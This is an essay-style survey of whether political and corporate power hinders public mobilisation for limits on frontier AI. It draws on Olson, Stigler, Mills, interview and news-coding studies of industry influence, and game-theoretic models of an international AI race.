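# Concentrated political and corporate power as an obstacle to mobilising against advanced AI risk

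## The claim and the ideas behind it

Advanced AI risk is the chance that highly capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments could put binding limits on what these companies build and release. Mobilisation means voters, workers, scientists, campaign groups and legislators organising to demand such limits.

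Some writers on AI risk think concentrated political and corporate power makes mobilisation difficult, largely regardless of how good the case for it is. In their view, officials want fast AI development for growth and national strength, companies want it for profit, and together they have enough power to stop limits and discourage the public from asking for any. This alignment can be called a "state-corporate coalition", but the term does not imply a conspiracy, since a minister and a chief executive can oppose the same bill for different reasons without ever having spoken.

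The claim runs together three statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

- Officials and firms want the same thing. This would be false if, say, officials wanted tight control over systems that firms wanted to sell freely.
- Together they can block limits. A shared wish isn't enough here. Limits have to fail that would have passed without the coalition's resistance, and plenty of bills die for lack of interest.
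- Their power keeps people from mobilising in the first place. This is the hardest to test, since the evidence would be a protest that never took place. A quiet public may feel powerless, but it may also be content, uninformed or busy with other things.

"Limits" can also mean many different measures. The mildest are disclosure duties, which oblige a company to publish its safety tests or report accidents. Outside audits go further, as do licences required to train a model above some level of capability. A pause stops development for a time, and a ban stops it for good. A disclosure duty takes up some staff time at a large company, while a ban could end its business, so resistance is unlikely to be equal across these measures. It may not even rise steadily with severity, since a licence that a large company can afford and a start-up can't might suit the large company. The passage of a disclosure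 law therefore doesn't show that a pause could pass too, nor does the defeat of a ban show that firms can stop disclosure.

### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

The idea that a few companies can beat a whole population is much older than AI. The economist Mancur Olson gave it its standard form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), which examined whether people who share an interest find it worthwhile, as individuals, to help pursue it. Often they don't. A good law benefits everyone it covers, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person does best by leaving the effort to others. Economists call this a collective action problem. Olson's economics dictionary article, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), gives the example of farmers who want a tariff. A farmer enjoys the higher crop price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied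 for it, and his dues alone would almost never determine whether the lobbying succeeded.

Whether members of a group act on a shared interest depends on the group's size. If an industry has only two large firms and both would gain from a tax loophole, either one may find it profitable to lobby alone. Each also notices what the other does, so they have reason to bargain over who pays. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, but in a group of a million, each gets only a millionth, and no member's failure to contribute affects any other member enough to be worth bargaining over.

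A hypothetical example shows how lopsided this can get. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI firms $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the firms would lose $5 billion, a net gain to society of $1 billion. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign for or against the rule would change its chance of passing by five percentage points.

| | The firms | The public |
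|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 300 million |
| Stake of each member | $1 billion | $20 |
| Stake of the whole group | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Value of the campaign to the whole group | $250 million | $300 million |
| Value of the campaign to each member | $50 million | $1 |

One firm could pay for the entire campaign and expect to break even. If the five split the cost, each spends $10 million for an expected return of $50 million. The public would get an even better return, with each person gaining an expected $1 for about 17 cents, but no individual has a financial reason to contribute. Someone who sends in 17 cents doesn't noticeably change the odds, and collects the $20 anyway if others pay and the rule passes. Someone who funded the whole campaign would spend $50 million for an expected gain of $1. Even finding out that the rule exists may take more time than $20 is worth.

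Olson's evidence is largely a list of groups that don't organise. He knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers, and he wrote that the unemployed had not organised anywhere. The large groups that do stay organised usually have what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that apply to members individually. For example, unions have made membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Established and well-placed groups have more of these incentives available than the poor do, and small groups of large firms organise more easily to begin with. Olson concluded that collective action has a "pro-establishment impact" on the whole. He added that even the groups able to organise usually take a long time to do it, which is a difficulty for anyone trying to build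 a movement around a technology that changes from year to year.

An AI catastrophe would cost each person more than $20, but this weakens Olson's argument less than one might think. If each person's stake is $100,000, a dollar's worth of effort must still shift the odds by one in 100,000 to pay for itself, and a letter to a senator probably does less than that. The assumption that people count only their own gains is weaker. A campaigner who gives even slight weight to 300 million strangers has much more reason to act, and volunteer movements against new technologies do exist. The firms may not be a cohesive group of five either. Where stakes differ, Olson expected the member with the most to lose to bear most of the cost while the others free-ride, so a rule that hurts one developer more than its rivals could leave it lobbying alone.

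### What firms want from rules

Olson's logic concerns who organises. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what organised industries get from the state. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) starts from the power to coerce, the one resource the state doesn't share with any citizen. An industry can use that power to obtain cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Keeping rivals out is better for the industry than cash, because new firms enter to share the cash. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new trunk carrier start up since its creation in 1938.

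Stigler explained why a democracy grants such favours even though the industry has fewer votes than the people it harms. Voters vote rarely, and for representatives who take positions on hundreds of issues, and no sensible voter studies a policy that costs him a few dollars. If a policy injures outsiders only slightly, "it will not pay non-X to discover this", where non-X is everyone outside the group that wants the policy. The industry, meanwhile, gives political parties the two things they need, votes and resources. A representative who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to work to replace him, and the gratitude of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards won't be enough to elect him. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning back to Olson. In its account, compact groups of producers solve their collective action problem and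 then face uninformed, unorganised consumers.

Stigler concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea became known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits on trucks, which competed with the railways, and Stigler tried to predict how strict each state would be. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when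 states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which Stigler admitted were "not robust". He also accepted that some rules are too onerous for any industry to choose, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and that not every large industry gets what it wants. Another assessment in ProMarket says that he "overclaims" in his most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman, in an essay summarised by the Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepted Stigler's insight without his absolutism. On Peltzman's reading, a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms. For example, proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is very expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators.

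Stigler's account fits the claim about AI badly, because he described industries that seek regulation and shape it to their purposes, whereas the state-corporate coalition is supposed to keep regulation away. Both can happen, but the evidence for each would be different. If AI companies behave like Stigler's airlines, the largest of them should welcome licences and expensive audits that smaller rivals can't afford, and fight only the limits that would constrain their own business. A chief executive's call for regulation would then not be evidence against capture unless we also knew which rule he wanted and who would bear the cost.

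People who want fewer limits can also use the same theory. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI and concludes that legislators should not write special statutes for new technologies, because companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape them. He would rely mostly on existing general law, such as liability for harm, contract and criminal law. This is a serious proposal for chatbot defamation or deepfake fraud, but it's much less convincing for catastrophic risk, because liability mostly applies after the damage, when there may be no one left who can pay or collect compensation. Still, anyone who blames capture for the lack of limits on AI should explain why those limits, once passed, would not be captured too.

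### Officials and executives as one circle

In Stigler's account officials and firms trade with each other, whereas the sociologist C. Wright Mills thought they had grown together. *The Power Elite* (Mills, 1956) describes the people at the top of American corporations, politics and the military as a loose set whose interests coincide at important points. They had similar schooling and careers, sat on the same committees, and moved between one another's jobs. Mills noticed that these moves were most common where interests already met, as between a regulatory agency and the industry it regulates.

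Mills avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it implied that business owners simply give the orders. He thought economic, military and political leaders each had some independence, and he described an "often uneasy coincidence" of their power. The claim about AI requires something close to this, which is much more modest than a plot. Mills was also stricter about evidence than some who borrow from him. He wrote that nobody can infer a person's policies from his background, so researchers should study what powerful people decide. In the case of AI, a list of officials who used to work for technology firms is weak evidence until someone shows what those officials did in office.

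Mills's theory is hard to disprove. He conceded that the elite has factions and conflicts over policy, but asserted that its common interests outweigh them, even across the boundaries of nations at war. If every dispute between a government and a company is treated as a conflict between factions of the elite, no dispute can count against the theory. For the theory to be usable, its proponents have to specify in advance what would count against it, such as a government imposing a costly limit that the largest developers unite to oppose.

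Mills is the thinker most relevant to the idea that power keeps people from mobilising. He thought genuine public debate between alternatives had declined. According to *Another Side of C.Wright Mills*, an essay in the journal Logos, *The Power Elite* presents elite power as both fostering and depending on a passive public. The public is also passive in Olson's account, but nobody has to make it so. The 300 million people in the worked example would stay at home even if the five firms spent nothing on discouraging them. Low turnout at AI protests therefore fits both accounts equally well. Supporting Mills would require signs that officials or firms had caused it, for instance by withholding information or persuading people that resistance was pointless.

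A Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the most famous warning of this kind. According to the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he spoke three days before he left office and said that the United States had built a permanent arms industry for the first time, with three and a half million people working directly in the defence establishment. He asked the country to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". By adding "whether sought or unsought", he allowed, as Mills did with "uneasy coincidence", that the influence can be real without anybody having schemed for it. He also warned, in a passage people quote less often, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". His remedy was an alert and knowledgeable citizenry, which Olson would not expect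 to find.

Eisenhower called the need for the complex imperative because he believed the country faced a hostile and ruthless rival. His speech is therefore awkward support for blaming the coalition alone, since he thought rivalry between states had created the coalition and still justified it. Teaching American History's introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)* notes that critics can fault him for overlooking how his own administration's nuclear weapons policy had helped the complex grow.

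### Three obstacles to a ban

In the literature on AI risk, the question of concentrated power comes up when authors ask why humanity doesn't simply stop developing more capable AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) sort the ways humanity might survive advanced AI into four kinds. One of them, which they call a cultural plateau, is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable, and it has to hold for thousands of years. The ban could allow present systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line would be fuzzy, or it could forbid machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Governments might enforce it by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips used to train large models.

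Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. One is disagreement about whether the threat exists. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, from an interview they source to the *New York Times* of April 2024. Amodei said that states could make industries do what they wanted in the world wars because everyone recognised an emergency, and that AI had so far produced only "a line on a graph". If he was right, states in 2024 could have overridden their companies but were not alarmed enough to do so.

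Another obstacle is incentive, which is easy to confuse with the claim about officials and firms. Cappelen and colleagues write of "a great temptation for governments and labs" to build very capable AI, because the systems have tempting commercial applications and machine learning engineers enjoy making them more powerful for its own sake. They add a related problem, points of no return, in which resisting further development gets harder as people build AI into their personal lives, public culture and the economy. But they note that governments and labs also have a motive not to destroy humanity.

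The argument treats governments and labs as tempted separately. It does not describe them acting together, and it does not mention lobbying, campaign money or captured regulators, so the paper is not evidence of a coalition that blocks limits on AI. The passage does support the statement that officials and firms want the same thing, but only weakly, because both of its reasons concern companies and their staff and neither explains what a government gets out of AI.

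The remaining obstacle is the race to build powerful AI. Whoever builds it collects the rewards while everyone shares the risk, so a party that stops alone gives up the rewards and is still exposed to its rivals' systems. Developers and their governments therefore face the same problem as Olson's farmers, and would face it even if they all agreed about the danger.

The public has only a small part in this account. Cappelen and colleagues write that a ban requires the relevant decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that its risks outweigh its benefits, and manage to coordinate. They mention public debate and AI accidents as two ways this could come about, but they don't ask whether voters could force unconvinced decision-makers to act. The claim about concentrated power amounts to saying that voters couldn't do this.

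In one of their scenarios, however, the people in charge might realise that ever more powerful AI threatens the arrangements that favour them, and ban it to entrench their own authority. Mills's elite would be well placed to impose such a ban. The outcome would then depend less on how much power officials and executives hold than on whether they expect to keep it once AI is more capable than they are.

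## The case that officials and firms jointly block limits on AI

Many of the people who accuse officials and firms of jointly blocking limits on AI worry more about wages, surveillance and civil rights than about catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress" in a 2025 report. It argued that the industry hoards power for a few people, partly by supporting political allies, and that the Trump administration had secured the loyalty of technology and financial elites. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, had argued in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that a few companies have more economic power than many nations and use it to stop policies from disturbing their business. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues accuse governments of complicity,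 describe them and the AI companies as "coalescing forces", and want policymakers to treat the result as an emergency.

The AI Now Institute is an awkward ally for anyone worried about advanced AI risk. It thinks prominent talk of existential risk is partly why the public doesn't see how the industry harms them, because that talk is often remote from people's material lives. It would rather organise people around data centres, government cuts and algorithms that set prices and wages. A movement could win its demands on prices and wages without limiting the training of frontier models.

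Researchers who study catastrophic risk have also treated corporate power as a barrier, though usually in passing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) defines a risk factor as something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. It suggests that AI could give corporations more lobbying power, which would hinder governments in responding to threats of every kind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that corporations have long lobbied to weaken the laws that restrict them, and raises the concern that companies with powerful AI could drown out citizens altogether. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) includes corporate power among the obstacles to governance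 in its long list of open problems. All three papers predate the legislation and elections of 2025 and 2026, so they are better read as arguments than as descriptions of the current situation.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's main example is a dispute between a government and two companies, which is nearly the opposite of a coalition. In 2021 Australia proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Australia passed an amended law after the two sides reached an agreement. The companies could clearly make regulation painful, but they couldn't stop it alone. For officials and firms to block limits jointly, the officials must have their own reasons to oppose those limits.

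### What each side gets from the other

National security is the most obvious of those reasons. Kevin Frazier's *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024) applied Eisenhower's warning to the Biden administration's new National Security Memorandum on AI. The memorandum committed the government to helping private developers obtain resources and talent, and told agencies to use frontier models in defence and intelligence. Only a handful of companies could supply such models. Google had spent more than $100 million training Gemini, and the cost of training leading models was growing perhaps 2.4-fold a year, so smaller companies had little hope of competing for the contracts. Frazier expected the memorandum's faster procurement to entrench the leading companies and give them the kind of misplaced power, "unaccountable to voters", that Eisenhower had feared.

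Frazier's precedent is Boeing, which held only 3.3% of American defence contracts but was one of three suppliers competing to launch national security satellites, so Congress had to plan for its possible bankruptcy. An official who similarly relies on three AI companies for intelligence work might hesitate to order one of them to stop training. But Congress's options included overseeing Boeing's defence programme and monitoring its finances, so dependence on a supplier can also be a reason to control it more closely.

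Another of Frazier's own examples counts against a simple version of the argument. Months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a nuclear test ban treaty, even though the arms industry Eisenhower had described was enormous by then. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the weapons laboratories could continue their work. A military-AI complex might similarly accept limits that don't affect its main work.

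In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden invoked Eisenhower and said he was concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex", as the Associated Press reported in *Biden warns of dangers of 'oligarchy' of ultra-rich* (2025). In the full text, *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (2025), he went straight on to misinformation and the decline of the press, then turned to AI, asking for safeguards and saying that America, not China, must lead its development. Biden had approved the memorandum Frazier attacked, and he evidently saw no contradiction between fearing the companies and wanting them to lead.

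Officials also want growth, and can get it by attracting data centres. According to the AI Now Institute, companies demand tax incentives before they will agree to build, and American states and localities stand to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The companies' job forecasts often don't separate permanent posts from temporary construction work. A governor can announce the investment straight away, while the lost revenue is spread thinly across taxpayers, who face Olson's collective action problem if they want to object. The companies get subsidised sites and, if officials cooperate, a quicker connection to the electricity grid. Chips fit the claim less well, because Washington has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, at a cost to the firms that make them.

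Police and intelligence agencies want surveillance, which companies can provide. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe partnerships between Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, and more than 2,000 American police departments. Leaked emails showed Ring employees encouraging police to share advertisements for its products and advising them on how to persuade reluctant residents to hand over footage. The case is small, but it involves a company and public officials directly trying to make the public more willing to cooperate, which the literature describes less often than companies lobbying ministers.

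Politicians also need campaign money. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues.

Exchanges like these don't turn officials against every limit, and they explain resistance to a pause much better than resistance to disclosure. A general has no obvious reason to oppose safety tests on software his own staff will rely on, and requiring companies to report accidents would hardly slow a data centre.

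### What 17 policy experts described

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with people who had observed industry influence to examine how it works in practice. Kevin Wei conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with European or British policy researchers. He approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. He showed the interviewees a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which were most relevant to AI.

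| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
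| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

Interviewees said companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and that a country has to choose between safety and innovation. Companies also publish their own safety policies before any law exists, and legislators then start from those. Wei and colleagues add that this can be beneficial, since a company's voluntary policy may be good.

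Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The study therefore supports the coalition claim better than it supports Stigler's view that industries seek regulation to keep out rivals.

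The interviews by Wei and colleagues give much less support to the stronger claim that companies already control policy. They count policy as captured only if companies influenced policymakers and the resulting policy harmed the public interest. By this standard, most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. The interviewees together named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but judging how far a policy departs from the public interest requires deciding how to weigh harm against goals such as innovation.

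The sample was small and not random, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they already knew. Showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted answers they wouldn't have volunteered. The numbers count the interviews that covered each channel but don't measure how much it changed policy, so donations could matter more than dinners even though fewer people brought them up. The interviews also took place before American legislators had passed most of the AI laws now on the books, so they are evidence about methods in early 2024 but not about who won later.

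### Advice, careers and research money

Officials who know little about AI need outside advice, and the people who know most often work for AI companies. Dickinson argues that in technology law generally, legislators who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant firms that have a stake in the answer. The former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about statistics that only the military can produce. Companies can widen the gap in knowledge by publishing less. An interviewee from a technology think tank pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although the industry norm at the time was to release some of that information.

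Hiring more technical staff is the obvious remedy, but companies have paid for some of those positions too. The former staffer thought extra expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the new staff absorbed the industry's outlook, or because they understood that a particular bill wouldn't work. Critics of the industry tend to assume the first explanation, but the interviews don't show which is right.

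Moves from government to technology companies create a similar problem. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister with a reputation for criticising technology companies. After he co-founded the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His change of position is better evidence than a job title alone, though it doesn't show that the hope of a job affected what he did in office. Another interviewee noted that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

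Two interviewees thought such moves were not yet a major issue, while others expected them to increase once there were rules to interpret. One predicted that they could become as common as they are in the defence sector, because a company's survival might depend on how an agency reads a single line of law.

Industry money reaches researchers as well as officials. Large AI models need computing power that universities generally can't afford, so academics often depend on companies for access. Myers West argues that companies have shaped the field for over a decade by influencing which careers pay, what wins prestige at conferences and what counts as progress. According to the former congressional staffer cited by Wei, companies can find academics who sincerely agree with them and support those people, which makes industry-friendly views more prominent without any individual compromising their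 beliefs.

This influence seems to have limits. Anwar and colleagues wrote their list partly to rebut the idea that academics without huge resources can no longer do useful work, and they see many openings for such academics in safety research. Birhane and colleagues complain that big technology companies sponsor the leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published their own paper and the one that published Wei's. The sponsorship did not stop either conference from publishing criticism.

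Birhane and colleagues also counted how often different forms of influence appear in the news. They read 100 articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. Using a list of 27 types of what they call capture mechanisms, they labelled 249 instances. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection and 3% of the Reuters stories, while people moving between government and companies appeared in 24% and 5%. Someone who follows the subject through articles shared by critics of the industry will get a very different impression from someone who reads Reuters. Neither lobbying figure measures how much lobbying took place, since most of it never makes the news.

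Labelling the articles also took some judgement. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, and at first their labels matched exactly for only 21 and had no overlap for 35. They then discussed the differences until they agreed or dropped the label. The list of labels is also very broad, and includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws.

One category, which bears directly on joint action, covers officials who repeat the industry's positions while giving little weight to others. It appeared most often with the argument that a country must stay competitive, a pairing found in eight articles. Birhane and colleagues treat this as governments adopting an industry framing. Industry could equally have adopted it from governments, since politicians worried about national competitiveness long before AI companies existed. The researchers say their study can't show whether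 any of these mechanisms caused a regulatory outcome.

### Demands that never arise

So far the influence has fallen mostly on officials. Power would explain weak mobilisation only if it also affected people who might otherwise demand limits on AI. Political scientists have argued about this kind of power since the early 1960s, when Robert Dahl studied New Haven by looking at who got their way in contested decisions. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

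Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses conflicts which never reach a decision. They imagined a professor who is angry about a university policy and plans to raise it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be the only one who objects. The minutes show no dispute, so a researcher who studies only decisions will conclude that everyone was content. Bachrach and Baratz thought people can use power to confine politics to questions that don't threaten them, by reinforcing the values and procedures that keep other questions out.

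Wei and colleagues cite this article when discussing agenda-setting, and their interviewees gave examples. An AI ethics researcher said companies keep attention on text and image generation so that military and police uses escape scrutiny. Other interviewees said companies push governments to regulate particular applications of AI rather than the underlying models. If that works, a legislature can debate AI for years without voting on whether to allow the training of more dangerous models.

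The professor in Bachrach and Baratz's example knows that he is angry. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power can work earlier, by shaping what people believe and want so that they never form a grievance and don't have to be silenced by threats or a rigged agenda. The belief that nobody can stop AI could have this effect, since few people campaign against something they think is inevitable. The AI Now Institute criticises this fatalism, but it blames both optimists and those who predict doom for treating the public as spectators. If campaigners against AI risk also spread fatalism, it is hard to attribute the whole effect to companies and officials.

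News coverage is a more concrete channel. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times* which found that 67% of quotations about AI came from representatives of technology companies and only 6% from civil society representatives. Readers who mainly hear from companies may well come to share their assumptions, but showing this would require evidence about the readers, not just a count of quotations. The experts Wei interviewed couldn't say whether the industry's public relations worked either, although one mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign.

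The danger in Lukes's theory is that someone has to decide what people's real interests are before claiming that power has kept people from seeing them. A person who enjoys using a chatbot and thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may be a victim of corporate persuasion, or may simply disagree. A campaigner who treats every indifferent voter as deceived has a theory as hard to disprove as Mills's.

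Critics of Bachrach and Baratz, including Nelson Polsby, raised a related objection. There are always countless things that nobody is demanding, so the absence of a campaign can't by itself prove that somebody suppressed one. The best reply is to compare two places where people have similar reasons to complain but the suspected power is much greater in one than in the other.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson traced much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. For years U.S. Steel took no public position. Its executives would agree that the smoke was terrible and then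 do nothing, which left campaigners without an opponent. Local leaders guessed how the company might react, and its reputation for power was enough to make them leave the subject alone.

Something similar may have happened in Washington in 2023. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei's interviewees reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If some of them dropped a proposal as a result, the firm influenced policy before it donated, and campaign finance records would not show that influence. The larger political funds that followed can deter officials in the same way, even in races where they never spend.

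Crenson's comparison is imperfect because Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law. Party bosses may prefer favours they can hand out one by one to clean air that everybody breathes. Crenson partly addressed this problem by studying 51 American cities, where he found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue if industry had a reputation for power. The people of Gary may also have understood their situation and put up with the smoke to keep their jobs. Lukes, who relied heavily on Crenson's study, assumed that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that cleaner air need not mean unemployment.

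The method is hard to apply to frontier AI. One could compare countries that have a major developer with similar countries that don't, and see whether people in the former ask for fewer limits. The effect is plausible, since Wei's European interviewees said that lobbyists appeal to national interest on behalf of local AI companies. But a country with no developer has little to restrict, and its citizens may stay quiet for that reason. People who live near the companies may also know more about the dangers. And residents of Gary could see the smoke, whereas people who agree on all the published facts about AI still disagree about whether it threatens them.

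Data centres are a closer comparison, because both the harm and the power to prevent it are local. The AI Now Institute reports that community campaigns led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. In Gary's state, the Citizens Action Coalition demanded a moratorium on the largest new data centres in October 2024. The companies involved include some of the richest in the world, and officials often want the investment, but people still complained about water, electricity bills and tax breaks. Residents can check these things without taking a view on whether AI will escape human control.

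## The case that rivalry between states and firms is the real barrier

A town can protect its water by turning away a data centre, whatever the next town decides, but a country that stops training frontier models is still exposed to the risks of those trained elsewhere. This is why Cappelen and colleagues counted the AI race among their obstacles to a ban. Some writers think the race explains much of what critics attribute to lobbying. On this view, governments would refuse strict limits even without lobbying by AI companies, because they fear what their rivals would do.

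Rival firms face the same problem as rival states, except that firms have a government above them. If OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow down but each feared the other, Congress could slow both with one law, and both should welcome it. Nobody can pass such a law for the United States and China. Competition among American firms therefore can't by itself explain why the United States lacks such limits. The explanation must also include fear of a foreign rival, or firms that don't want limits even when all their competitors have to obey them.

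### How beliefs about danger change the game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 points from peaceful use of the AI it already has. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 4. But each state that races also adds some chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100 points.

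If both governments put that chance at 1% per racer, racing alone is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and being left behind is worth 0 − 1 = −1. When both race, the risk is 2%, so each gets 4 − 2 = 2. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Danger of 1% per racer | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

Government A does better by racing whether B holds back (7 against 6) or races (2 against −1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. The two governments would need something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections backed by sanctions.

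Now suppose both governments put the danger at 3% per racer and leave everything else the same.

| Danger of 3% per racer | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

Racing alone is now worth only 5, so neither government wants to break a truce that it expects the other to keep. But if B races, A still prefers to race too (−2 rather than −3). This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may each chase a passing hare if they doubt the others. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the governments trust each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. At exactly 50%, both choices are worth 1.5 points on average.

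The two tables differ only in how dangerous the states believe racing to be. If they believe each racer adds less than a 2% chance of catastrophe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2% and 4%, they are in a stag hunt. Above 4%, a state should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would add more danger than advantage. These thresholds depend on invented numbers. If the catastrophe meant losing 1,000 points, they would fall to 0.2% and 0.4%.

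The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A puts it at 3% and B at 1%, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Persuading only one government achieves little in this range, because both must be alarmed and each must know that the other is.

The example also assumes that every racer adds its own risk. If one reckless builder is enough to cause a global catastrophe, a second adds little risk. Even a government terrified of the system then gains almost nothing by staying out alone, though it would still much prefer that nobody built it.

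### What the papers on the race assume

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, puts AI development in the prisoner's dilemma. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- several actors choose independently;
- each has a yes-or-no choice that can harm the others;
- defecting pays better whatever the others do;
- everyone would be better off if all cooperated;
- nobody can easily enforce a deal.

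Dasdan concludes that AI meets all five, and that coordination would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because the same systems have civilian and military uses and cheating is hard to detect. He cites as evidence the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons.

The paper is preliminary, and Dasdan wrote it with AI assistance. Its drone example is weak because countries already fighting each other have unusually little reason for restraint. A bigger problem is that the argument requires defecting to always be the better choice, which is the point in dispute. Defecting is always better in the 1% table but not in the 3% table. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma Dasdan draws on, discussed the stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma. The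 yes-or-no choice also leaves out audits, disclosure and every other measure short of a halt.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from a much higher estimate of the danger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They still think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he thinks others would build superintelligence without him,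 reasoning that fits a situation in which a single builder is enough for disaster.

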